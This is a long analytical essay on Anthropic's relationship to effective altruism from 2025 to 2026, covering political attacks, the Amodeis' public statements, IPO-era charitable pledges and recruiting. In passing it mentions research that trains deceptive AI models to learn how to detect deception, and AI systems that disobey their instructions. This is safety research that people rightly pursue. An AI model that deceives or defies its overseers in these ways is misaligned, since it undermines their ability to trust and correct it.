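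## Political attacks on Anthropic's ties and its changed wording, October 2025 to September 2026

The March 2025 Wired interview had mostly upset effective altruists. In October 2025, President Trump's AI adviser publicly attacked Anthropic over regulation.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who ran its policy work, set off the dispute by publishing a talk he had given in Berkeley. He described advanced AI as "a real and mysterious creature" and argued that AI companies should be open about what they are building and listen to people's concerns. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI and Crypto Czar", replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was trying to get rules written that would suit it and burden its rivals. When Reid Hoffman, an early OpenAI investor and a large Democratic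 donor, defended Anthropic, Sacks answered that its real agenda was to "backdoor Woke AI" through states like California. None of Sacks's posts in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* mentions effective altruism.

Dario Amodei (2025) replied on 21 October, without naming Sacks, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that Anthropic had a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department, had praised Trump's AI plan and had hired both Republicans and Democrats. It had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate had also rejected, by 99 votes to 1. It had also supported a California bill that makes large AI developers publish their safety protocols. Amodei said the bill would not hurt startups because it exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Against the charge of "woke"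 AI, he cited a study by a conservative think tank that found Anthropic's main model less politically biased than most of its major competitors.

Amodei did not mention effective altruism. The closest he came was a sentence about hiring people for "expertise, integrity, and competence", which was about party politics. The omission is hard to count as distancing, because he was answering charges about regulation, startups, China and bias, which had nothing to do with his early giving. 404 Media thought he was mainly trying to calm investors.

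### Overlap without affiliation

Daniela Amodei gave a new answer about effective altruism in a 2026 TIME article, almost certainly the cover story by Harry Booth and Billy Perrigo in the April 6 issue (TIME, 2026). Booth had spent three days at Anthropic's headquarters. While he and Perrigo were working on the story, a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon became public, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". Booth writes in *Behind my first TIME cover* that no American company had received that designation before.

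Amodei told TIME that some people "overlap with a political ideology in some ways" without having a political affiliation. "That's more how I would think about it," she said.

She still declined the label, as she had in Wired in 2025. But in Wired she had also said that she was no expert and that the term was outdated. This time she said neither, and she conceded some common ground. She did not explain how much she agreed with, or whether she was speaking for herself or for Anthropic. Her brother had been more openly sympathetic on Hard Fork three years earlier.

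The comparison works well for beliefs, because an American can agree with most of a party's platform, never register with it and honestly call themselves an independent. It works less well for the Amodeis' history. If the independent had married one of the party's founders and run a company that gave the party's chief executive a say in choosing its directors, most people would expect to be told. One of those ties ended in January 2026, when Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism left Anthropic's trust, so Amodei's description was more accurate that spring than it would have been a year earlier.

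But in the same paragraph, TIME wrote that Anthropic had "deep roots" in effective altruism, that both Amodeis began donating to GiveWell in their twenties, and that Daniela's husband now worked on safety policy at the company.

### A new position or a new presentation

On the day the article came out, an EA Forum user called anormative compared the two answers and called the difference "a notable change". The thread that followed, in *anormative's quick takes*, was much shorter and calmer than the one about Wired.

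One user was not persuaded and quoted TIME's whole paragraph. This user thought Amodei was saying that Anthropic's leaders share the movement's principles but do not belong to it, and that she was managing their reputation after FTX. Another user agreed with that reading but still found the answer warmer than the old one. The user anormative thought Amodei was in effect describing "'lowercase' effective altruists", who hold the ideas but stay out of the community. The first user replied that Amodei's underlying position had not changed and that people "close to money" speak in public only to shape opinion.

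The skeptic is probably right about her position, because nothing she told TIME contradicts "I don't identify with that terminology", and she could have believed both statements in both years. But this is a weak objection to the new answer, since burner2 had criticized her candor in the Wired interview, not her position.

Nobody in the thread knew why she had changed her wording. One participant guessed that people had laughed at the Wired answers until Anthropic could no longer keep to them. The same person considered the new answer more accurate but thought incentives explained more of it than other readers assumed. That is plausible, and so is the duller possibility that a different journalist asked a different question. A wish to please Washington is a poor explanation, because it would have been a reason to admit to less. (She may have given the interview before the Pentagon dispute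 became public.)

TIME also reported that the Amodeis "have never publicly embraced the EA label". The strongest evidence critics have cited against this is the public 2017 wedding website, where Daniela endorsed the movement by name. She did not call herself an effective altruist there, and Dario did not use the label in his pledge or blog post.

TIME's sentence is therefore correct, but only because it includes the word "label". If TIME had written "never publicly embraced effective altruism", it would have been wrong about Daniela.

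### The administration attacks effective altruism by name

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with seven posts on X. He wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, and that "neither company is acting responsibly." *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

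Several AI executives, including Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, called for slower development around the same time. Trump responded on 14 September by telling Nvidia's chief executive that "the robots will not be taking over" and that the whole thing was a hoax.

Trump's officials blamed effective altruism. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian." *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) adds that Sacks, by then a former AI czar, placed groups linked to effective altruism in a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that was pushing for tougher rules. Sacks had made much the same complaint about regulation in October 2025, but he now tied it to effective altruism.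 By 17 September the administration was running a meme campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy, according to *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026).

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm the United States military into submission", apparently referring to the contract dispute with Anthropic. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, explains why the movement suits Trump as a target. A 2024 survey found that its members were highly educated, 70% left-leaning, 75% white and 69% male, with an average age of 32, so opponents can easily caricature them as an out-of-touch elite. Some members have argued for open borders. Forlini also thinks opponents of regulation attack the movement to discredit a much wider fear of AI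 before it leads to new laws.

That explanation fits the surveys of public awareness, which found that very few Americans had heard of effective altruism. Officials were introducing most of their audience to the term, so they could hardly have been exploiting an existing dislike of it, and they could give it whatever meaning they liked.

There is little sign that this worked. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and reports that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began. The campaign may not have caused this growth, because Coxon's posts and the executives' warnings reached the public in the same weeks.

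### The case against Jacob Coxon

Critics soon used Coxon's links to effective altruism against him. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who has long worked toward artificial general intelligence, made the fullest version of this argument in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argued that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer", not an ordinary programmer frightened by his work. In Goertzel's account, Coxon had made up his mind before he entered the industry and then timed his departure with help from a network skilled at handling the media.

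Goertzel found that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two of the movement's grant funds. According to the Capital Research Center, Coxon received $20,159 in 2022 from a "long-term future scholarship" program at Good Ventures, the Moskovitz and Tuna foundation. Goertzel concedes that the exact figure is "online gossip", because records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public.

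The fellowship is weak evidence of Coxon's beliefs, because the money went to Newspeak House, whose fellows need not share its funders' views. The scholarship, if confirmed, would be better evidence, since a program with that name presumably chose people who cared about the long-term future. If Goertzel is right about both, Coxon was probably worried about AI before he joined OpenAI, and journalists who described a sudden awakening should have mentioned his background.

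Goertzel's claim that the resignation was orchestrated has much weaker support. His main evidence is that 80,000 Hours has long advised people to take jobs at leading AI labs and change them from within, which he calls the movement's "playbook". That advice is public, and it doesn't show that anybody helped Coxon plan his exit. Coxon also reportedly left two months before his shares vested, and someone planning a publicity stunt could have waited for them. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fears seem "heartfelt" and that the career advice "isn't a stupid idea".

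Coxon's past also has no bearing on whether the labs are behaving recklessly. Hubinger, who had an inside view and strong professional reasons to disagree, said Coxon was correct. Critics could dismiss Hubinger too for moving in the same circles, but ignoring everyone with a tie to the movement would exclude many of the people who know AI safety best.

### The White House memo

A memo that attacks effective altruism and mentions the Amodeis began circulating inside the White House in the week of 21 September. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, obtained a copy. They report that an unnamed political adviser to Trump, who does not work for the White House, wrote it with Trump in mind.

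According to the adviser, effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline", and Dario Amodei helped build the movement's network. The adviser also named Daniela Amodei, whose husband had led a major grantmaker, and called these family and professional links "The Anthropic knot".

Anthropic's critics had real evidence to draw on. While Karnofsky was still running Open Philanthropy, the New York Times reported that some Anthropic staff wore clothing from effective altruism conferences to the office. It also found so many social and professional ties between the company and the movement that they were hard to track, according to the EA Forum post *NY Times feature on Anthropic*.

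The claim about Dario Amodei overstates his role. He was an early supporter of the movement and later an adviser, but other people, including his brother-in-law, Karnofsky, founded its main organizations. Calling Karnofsky a builder of the network would have been accurate.

The adviser also accused effective altruists of putting various groups ahead of ordinary Americans. Each accusation has some basis in the movement, but most have a weaker connection to the Amodeis.

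| Whom the movement supposedly puts first | Basis in effective altruism | Documented link to the Amodeis or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| "Foreigners over citizens" | Counts everyone's wellbeing equally, and money goes further in poor countries | Dario Amodei's early donations to health charities abroad |
| "Shrimp over families" | Many members give priority to animal welfare, and some argue that shrimp matter | None in the memo |
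| "Future hypothetical people over the living" | Longtermists treat the far future as a key priority | Anthropic's stated aim of good outcomes for humanity "in the long run" |
| "Possible machine minds over Americans" | Some members study whether AI could have interests | Anthropic's hiring of a model welfare lead |

The word "over" is misleading. A donor who pays to vaccinate infants in Africa because it saves more lives per dollar is treating those infants as equal to American ones. The accusation about future people is the fairest of the four, because some longtermists think the number of people who may one day live should outweigh most present concerns. But Anthropic's stated aim does not commit it to that view, and a company can study whether AI systems have interests without ranking those interests above anyone else's.

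The adviser then listed things likely to repel a conservative reader, including abortion, veganism and civil-rights-style protections for "digital minds". Curi and Caputo note that the adviser did not directly tie any of these to Dario Amodei. The adviser also made sure to mention Sam Bankman-Fried, without connecting him to the items on the list. This is guilt by association, because a reader who finds the Amodeis in the same document as Bankman-Fried and other people's opinions will probably connect them without the adviser having to defend the connection.

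A week earlier, the conservative commentator David Strom had openly linked Anthropic to Bankman-Fried in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026). "Financial" is accurate, because Bankman-Fried's companies supplied most of Anthropic's early money. "Spiritual" is wrong, because Dario Amodei was interested in effective giving before Bankman-Fried took up earning to give, and Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic before Bankman-Fried invested.

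Effective altruism was only one of the complaints about Amodei. People close to the administration told Curi and Caputo that he was an easy target because of his politics as well as his warnings about AI. One senior official recalled that when Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting with Trump months earlier, the White House advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird". A Democratic donor with money in an AI company was also hostile to effective altruism, calling its beliefs "crazy" and "dangerous".

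Three days after the memo became public, *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (Curi, 2026) reported that Amodei's critics had aimed another briefing at the president, designed to make Amodei look bad.

### Dario Amodei's real and simulated words

For Anthropic's side, Curi and Caputo used the 2025 Wired answers from Daniela Amodei and Amanda Askell rather than the comparison with a political ideology, which was more recent and more candid. The older answers may be easier to quote, since "I don't identify with that terminology" is short and needs no explanation.

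They also wrote that Dario Amodei had insisted in press interviews that he was not a member of the movement, and linked to a Vanity Fair article. Amodei did not give that interview. Vanity Fair acknowledged in the article that its writer had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to simulate the conversation. The simulated Amodei does not seem to make the denial either, and even if he did, a language model's guess at what Amodei might say is not evidence of what he thinks.

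Amodei declined the effective altruist label on Hard Fork. Scribner was more careful than Curi and Caputo, writing that neither of the Amodeis has identified as an effective altruist and that the movement had deep ties to Anthropic's early staff and funders.

Dario Amodei's clearest statement in September 2026 was about Coxon. "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," he said, as quoted by paddo. He then published a plan to keep building AI. Amodei was agreeing with much of the warning that officials would soon dismiss as effective altruist ideology, but he neither accepted nor rejected that label.

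## Anthropic's public offering and its staff's giving, October to December 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Until then, people debating its leaders' ties to effective altruism had mostly compared statements. The offering set a market price for shares that the founders and many employees had promised to charity. Outsiders can now start to check whether the donors keep their promises and which causes they choose.

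Anthropic's founders and staff would show that they are generous by keeping their promises to give, but the causes they choose will be better evidence of how much effective altruism influences them. Most of that evidence will take time to arrive, because many employees reportedly cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

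### The founders' promise to give away 80%

*Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026) quotes a January 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic's founders had each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Pollard describes the pledge as 80% of their equity and values it at $112 billion at the offering price.

If $112 billion is 80% of the founders' shares, their shares were worth $140 billion in total, or about 9% of the company. That is an average of $20 billion for each of the seven founders, of which each would give away $16 billion and keep $4 billion. Because the pledge is a percentage, a 10% fall in the share price would reduce its value by $11.2 billion.

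The founders' pledge predates the offering. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, which covers October 2022 to May 2023, Vendrov (2026) recalls a recruiter asking whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity and adding that all the co-founders had made the pledge. Vendrov wrote down very little at the time and warns that he is describing one junior employee's experience. If he remembers correctly, Anthropic was asking recruits for very large charitable commitments around the time FTX's collapse was making effective altruism's name a liability.

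The founders will also lose less power by donating their shares than most founders would. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the offering, describes a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no right to profits. A company made up of the seven founders holds it. They could therefore give away 80% of their ordinary shares and still outvote all the other shareholders combined, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board.

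It is unclear whether anyone could force the founders to pay. A general promise to give to charity is usually hard to enforce because no particular charity has a claim to the money. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects the sense of danger and promise around AI to make new donors from the industry act more urgently.

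### Employees' shares and the company's own fund

Anthropic employees other than the founders had pledged shares "worth billions" by January, according to Amodei. The company matches employees' gifts of shares with its own. About half of its staff take part, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). That is roughly 2,600 of the company's 5,300 employees.

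The company pays its match in Class N shares, which give the charities that receive them no vote in running Anthropic. The other shareholders bear the cost, because issuing new shares slightly reduces the part of the company that each existing share represents. According to The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, the financial figures Anthropic showed prospective investors included a non-cash expense for its charitable commitments.

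Anthropic also works with companies that run donor-advised funds. With these accounts, a donor gives assets to a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. The donor cannot take the gift back but can leave it in the account for years. An employee could therefore keep a pledge in full before any working charity, effective altruist or not, received any money.

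On 18 October, a month before the offering, Anthropic itself also promised 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, those shares would be worth $75 billion. The board may add another 2% for every 50% that the company's value rises above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion and Anthropic's value reached $2.25 trillion, the board could raise the fund's share to 7%, worth about $158 billion.

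Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the fund, which is not a charity, as a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. It says Anthropic chose this structure so that the fund could switch between forms of giving. The fund might donate large sums to ordinary nonprofits or pay money directly to "specific populations". Anthropic's main example is helping workers through the disruption that AI may cause. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

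| Commitment | Approximate size | How binding it is | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 80% of their shares, $112 billion | No known legal obligation | Timing and recipients |
| Employees' pledges, with the company's match | Billions of dollars by January 2026 | Final once the shares reach a donor-advised fund or other charity | Recipients, and when the money leaves the accounts |
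| Public benefit fund | 5% of Anthropic's shares, $75 billion | Depends on stockholder approval, and Anthropic keeps control | Recipients, timing and any further 2% |

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its clearest legal duty is to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people it affects, and its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". That duty does not require it to donate anything.

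### What the promises might add up to

TechCrunch estimated on the day of the offering that it could bring $156 billion to charity, $44 billion more than the founders' pledge alone. Anthropic used a broader measure when it announced the public benefit fund, saying that about 20% of its shares would go to the "public good", including the fund and the founders' and employees' commitments.

A fifth of a $1.5 trillion company is $300 billion, nearly twice TechCrunch's estimate. If TechCrunch left out the public benefit fund, which still belongs to Anthropic, that would explain $75 billion of the gap. The remaining $69 billion could come from different assumptions about the share price or about how much employees will give. Neither total is a forecast of what charities will receive in any given year.

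Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, calculated in May that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended philanthropy. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, warned Pollard that spending that much money well is hard and "not an automatic step".

### How much is going to effective altruist causes

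There is no public total for gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff to organizations linked to effective altruism. Even a small part of their giving would greatly increase the movement's funding. A tenth of the founders' pledge would be $11.2 billion, compared with the more than $8 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014.

The best evidence so far is what employees have said about their plans. The writer Jasmine Sun spoke to dozens of them and reported in the New York Times that their most common conversation about the offering was where to donate their newly valuable stock. Shultz, citing TechCrunch, notes that some employees have reportedly suggested that part of their giving will go to organizations oriented toward effective altruism. On 15 November, the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research released an interview with a current Anthropic employee, which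 Shultz uses in his case against the company. Sun's reporting is more informative about the staff as a whole, since one employee's views are a poor guide to those of 5,300 colleagues.

Charities linked to the movement are hopeful but have little new money to report so far. The director of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, told Pollard he had connected with a couple of Anthropic employees and expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing to grow. It has raised investment for a supply chain of cheap mobile phones, because recipients need a phone to get the money.

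Some existing donors are already spending more because they expect others to follow. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion and said it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". This reasoning about timing is popular among effective altruists. If a charity expects $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year, an extra $100,000 will probably do more good now, while money is scarce. The increase is therefore an early effect of the AI boom on the movement, but it is not a gift from Anthropic's staff.

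Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who founded Coefficient Giving, were also early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson told the New York Times that in 2025 they had moved their stake into a nonprofit, which they have not named, to avoid profiting personally. This is probably the clearest case of Anthropic shares going to a charity with links to effective altruism, but because the donors already supported the movement, it is not evidence of what the company's staff believe.

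Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that at least one of Anthropic's co-founders would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings program for American children. This is the only gift from a founder reported in the news, and it does not fit effective altruism. An effective altruist would normally expect the same money to do far more good in a poor country. The donation might be meant to improve relations with an administration that had spent the autumn attacking the company, so it is weak evidence of what the founders will do with the rest of their billions.

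At a public discussion in April 2025, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a better sign of how at least two of the founders think. He recalled a car ride with Dario Amodei, when both were doctoral students, that they spent talking about "thoroughly investigating what kinds of charitable causes could do the most good." That is close to the definition of effective altruism, a term Daniela Amodei had called outdated in Wired only weeks before Kaplan spoke. However, Kaplan was describing an old interest and did not use the label.

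### Critics who see a revival

Several critics took the new wealth as proof that effective altruism had returned or had never left. The day after the offering, Shultz wrote that Anthropic now employed many rich people who were open effective altruists, effective altruists "hiding in plain sight", or at least curious about the movement. His evidence was that the company encourages new hires to commit equity to charity and had set up the public benefit fund, and that its staff kept discussing where to donate.

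The fund is the weakest part of Shultz's case. Helping workers who lose their jobs to AI is not a typical effective altruist cause, and Anthropic could want to do it out of ordinary concern or for good publicity. The staff conversations are stronger evidence, since effective altruists are unusually concerned with choosing between charities. But his category of people "hiding in plain sight" makes his claim hard to test, because he can count employees as effective altruists even if they deny it.

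Stock doubts the employees' motives more than their denials. She writes that being an effective altruist is not compulsory at Anthropic, "but it probably helps", and cites Vendrov, who was unsure whether his job offer depended on his answer about donating. He agreed to the pledge, then resigned before he received any shares. His uncertainty is a reasonable ground for suspicion about the company in 2022 and 2023, but a weaker one for 2026, when about half the staff did not take part in the matching program and evidently kept their jobs.

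She also argues that utilitarians, who judge actions by their total effect on wellbeing, can easily persuade themselves that whatever benefits them benefits everyone. A donor might buy a mansion to impress other rich people and win them over to the cause. This is a fair warning about how people might spend what they keep, since an average founder who fulfilled the pledge exactly would still have $4 billion.

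In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues more broadly that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth and building an oligarchy. The hoarding charge fits poorly with people who have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, unless they break the promise. The oligarchy charge is harder to dismiss, because the founders' special share lets them give up most of their wealth and keep most of their voting power. But that arrangement has nothing to do with effective altruism, and founders of other technology companies have also kept control through special shares.

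On 5 December, the development economist Scharpf (2026) objected in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* that effective altruism takes credit for other people's work. She pointed out that Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee pioneered randomized trials to find out which anti-poverty programs work, years before effective altruism had a name. They won a Nobel Prize for it in 2019. She called the movement "moral laundering" because, in her view, promises to give away billions excuse reckless ways of making them. Her main example at Anthropic was that the company went public while warning investors that its technology might be catastrophic.

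She is right about the economists, though effective altruism was not invented in Silicon Valley either. Her point also helps people who decline the label, because if economists were comparing charities by their results before the movement existed, someone can give that way today without being an effective altruist.

Rich people have also given away fortunes for reasons unrelated to effective altruism. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie did so a century before the movement began, and the Gates Foundation was using data to fight disease in poor countries before anyone coined the name. The size of a gift is therefore weak evidence that the donor is an effective altruist, much weaker than the donor's explanation for choosing one charity over another, such as the one Dario Amodei gave in 2010.

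Even if every gift went to effective altruist charities, that would not refute the statement "I do not identify as an effective altruist". It would be stronger evidence against the claim that Anthropic has little to do with effective altruism, and that claim would be very hard to defend if the company's shares became the movement's largest source of money.

Individual Anthropic employees could make effective altruist organizations rich even as those organizations and the company drifted further apart, so the money would not necessarily give the movement more influence over Anthropic. Nine days after the offering, Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company was losing allies who had helped make it, and described an acrimonious split with the AI safety movement.

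### How the movement responded

Effective altruism's leaders treated the attention as an opportunity. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP in early November that the movement should respond to the scrutiny by being more open, since outsiders now wanted to know about it. He admitted that its ideas are strange enough for people to sincerely misinterpret them, and said the movement could explain them better. After several difficult years, he said, "We're on an up right now", citing attendance at the movement's New York conference in mid-October.

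Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told AFP that having no leader or spokesperson was a good thing, even if it meant that "sometimes the story doesn't get told." That is a disadvantage when critics tell the story instead. AFP overstated Amodei's distancing in a photo caption that eNCA published with the interview, writing that he "now denies any link" to the movement. On Hard Fork, he had denied only being an effective altruist.

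In the remarks AFP published, neither Robinson nor Hoeijmakers asked people at AI companies to use the label openly. Such a request would have been awkward because the movement's members disagree about whether it should be an identity. Shanil Wijesinghe, who attended the New York conference, called it "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement", which is close to the advice Helen Toner gave in 2014.

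The movement's charities have also tried to learn from losing Sam Bankman-Fried's money. The director of Wild Animal Initiative told Pollard that effective altruists now know not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and that he expects midsize donors to play a disproportionately large role. Thousands of employees giving separately would be safer than one billionaire, because no single arrest or change of heart could end the funding. But if most of them are giving Anthropic shares, those gifts would all lose value at once if the share price fell.

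## Effects on recruiting

Anthropic hired many of its first employees from the effective altruism community. When its leaders played down that connection, they may have changed who applied for jobs. They may have put off candidates motivated by effective altruism, who might feel disowned or start to doubt the company's honesty. Alternatively, they could have made Anthropic more attractive to other candidates, while effective altruists, who knew its history, kept applying.

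A fast-growing company will hire many people from outside the movement whatever its leaders say, so the number of outsiders does not help much in choosing between these predictions. A better test is whether effective altruists stopped joining after Dario Amodei's Hard Fork interview in July 2023 or the Wired article in March 2025. Nobody seems to have published how many effective altruists work at Anthropic or OpenAI, or how many people took jobs there on the advice of 80,000 Hours. The best available evidence is a few well-documented careers, some rough estimates and complaints from people who work on AI safety.

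### Karnofsky's unannounced hiring

Anthropic hired Holden Karnofsky in January 2025 without announcing it. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported the hire on 13 February, after he had added the job to his LinkedIn profile. Anthropic confirmed that he was a "member of the technical staff" who reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. He was working on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models.

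The company may have kept quiet to distance itself from effective altruism, since a company proud of those ties might have publicized hiring a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. But his marriage to the company's president was another reason to keep quiet, and Mathews and Goldman presented his arrival as one more family connection among its leaders.

Karnofsky explained the move to Wiblin in a July 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours. For years, working on AI safety had mostly meant theorizing or trying to persuade people to care. Now, Karnofsky said, there was plenty of concrete work to do, and he listed 39 projects, such as training deceptive AI models in order to learn how to detect deception. He also thought only a company with competitive models could do some of the most useful work. His wife's shares gave him a large financial stake in Anthropic, so nobody would have regarded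 him as independent even if he had worked elsewhere.

He is a poor test of either prediction because, through his marriage, he could learn what Anthropic's leaders thought of effective altruism without reading Wired.

The interview is more useful as evidence about 80,000 Hours, the movement's main careers organization. Karnofsky recorded it four months after the Wired article and argued in it that for many people a job at a company like Anthropic would be the best way to influence how advanced AI turns out. He said the field needed lawyers, security specialists and operations staff as well as researchers. Wiblin raised the objection that Anthropic speeds up the race it worries about, but 80,000 Hours was still willing to promote jobs there. The interview is only weak evidence of how 80,000 Hours treated vacancies at OpenAI.

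Karnofsky also described recruiting as a way to put pressure on rivals. If good researchers prefer to work for a responsible company, its competitors will lose staff until they improve their own safety practices. This requires candidates to know that Anthropic is careful, but not that effective altruists helped build it. An executive who accepted this theory would have good reason to talk often about safety and rarely mention the movement.

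### Carlsmith's reasons and doubts

Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic is a better test. He had worked full-time at Open Philanthropy since the start of 2019 and later led the team that examined the beliefs behind its choice of causes, especially those about AI. Carlsmith (2025) recalled in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the team wanted to explain its views on AI the way GiveWell explains the case for malaria nets, so that a stranger who distrusted the staff could check the reasoning.

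He published the post on 3 November 2025, shortly before he started at Anthropic. His new job was to help design Claude's "model spec" or constitution, the document that describes how the model should think and behave. He gave some weight to the objection that this work might not matter much, because the AI systems most likely to cause a catastrophe are those that disobey their instructions. But he thought that an AI could also do terrible harm by following badly written instructions, and that he was especially well placed to help write better ones. He also wanted to see how ideas he had developed from a distance would work in practice.

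Most of the post is about reasons for someone worried about AI safety to stay away.

| Concern about working at Anthropic | Carlsmith's answer |
|---|---|
| The company may do more harm than good by speeding up the AI race | It probably does more good, though he is less sure than he would like to be |
| People outside the labs are better placed to push for limits on AI development | Limits are extremely important, but labs can help bring them about, and someone also has to learn how to make AI safe |
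| Anthropic already employs too much of the AI safety community's talent | This is a real problem, and he accepts that he is adding to it |
| Employees cannot speak freely in public | He needs approval only for writing about his work at the company |
| Colleagues and company shares could bias his judgment | He will keep talking to people with other views and make sure he can afford to leave |
| The public may take his move as an endorsement | He sets out his disagreements with Anthropic in the post |

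Those disagreements were severe. Carlsmith put the chance that the technology would destroy humanity's future at 10 percent or more. He thought that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

Anthropic's statements about effective altruism are not among his main concerns, although the Wired article had come out only about seven months before. He showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, but he is unlikely to have left the subject out for fear of offending them, since he told readers in the same post that his new employer had a serious chance of helping to cause human extinction.

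The distancing did not deter Carlsmith, a well-informed candidate with a long career in effective altruism. His case cannot show how many others it deterred, because people who decide not to apply for a job rarely explain why in public.

His worry about talent is more informative than his own decision. By late 2025, people in AI safety were arguing that Anthropic had hired too many of them. They feared that this would encourage groupthink, make people reluctant to criticize the company, and leave too much of the field dependent on one employer. They would have been unlikely to complain about this if Anthropic's leaders had been driving such candidates away. The complaint is therefore evidence against the first prediction, but it doesn't refute it, because many safety researchers have never been effective altruists.

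### Safety researchers who left OpenAI

Anthropic also gained researchers from OpenAI's troubles in 2024. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May and joined Anthropic the same month. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment. He stayed for only about six months.

Both companies had distanced themselves from effective altruism by then, so the distancing alone does not explain well why researchers left one for the other. OpenAI did so more harshly, and an effective altruist might have felt less welcome there after the board crisis. But Leike's public complaints about OpenAI's priorities are enough to explain his departure. Carlsmith likewise wrote that he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors because he preferred its attitude to safety.

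Zarkesh (2026), who joined Anthropic in October 2024, gave a similar reason in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Zarkesh recalls believing that the world would be better off if the people building advanced AI understood its dangers and would make sacrifices to avoid them. Zarkesh still thinks Anthropic "selects for altruistic employees and leaders", but quit in the summer of 2026, partly after losing confidence that the company's existence made the world better. A franker answer to Wired would not have changed that judgment.

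These accounts suggest that candidates who cared about AI safety paid far more attention to how each lab behaved than to what it called itself. But the accounts all come from people who had a choice to justify, and someone who changes employers may prefer to cite principles rather than a higher salary.

### From 40 employees to more than 5,000

Anthropic had about 40 employees when Ivan Vendrov arrived in late 2022. According to Nolan, most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, and many had a background in effective altruism.

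Even then, not everyone had come for the same reason. Vendrov remembers someone saying at lunch that they were all there because they worried about "x-risk", or threats to human survival. A teammate answered that some of them thought the technology was "really cool" and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, they changed the subject. Vendrov had been leaning toward a short contract at OpenAI until one of Anthropic's co-founders told him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted him.

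If the 40 people at Anthropic when Vendrov joined had all been effective altruists and had all stayed, they would now make up less than 1% of its roughly 5,300 employees.

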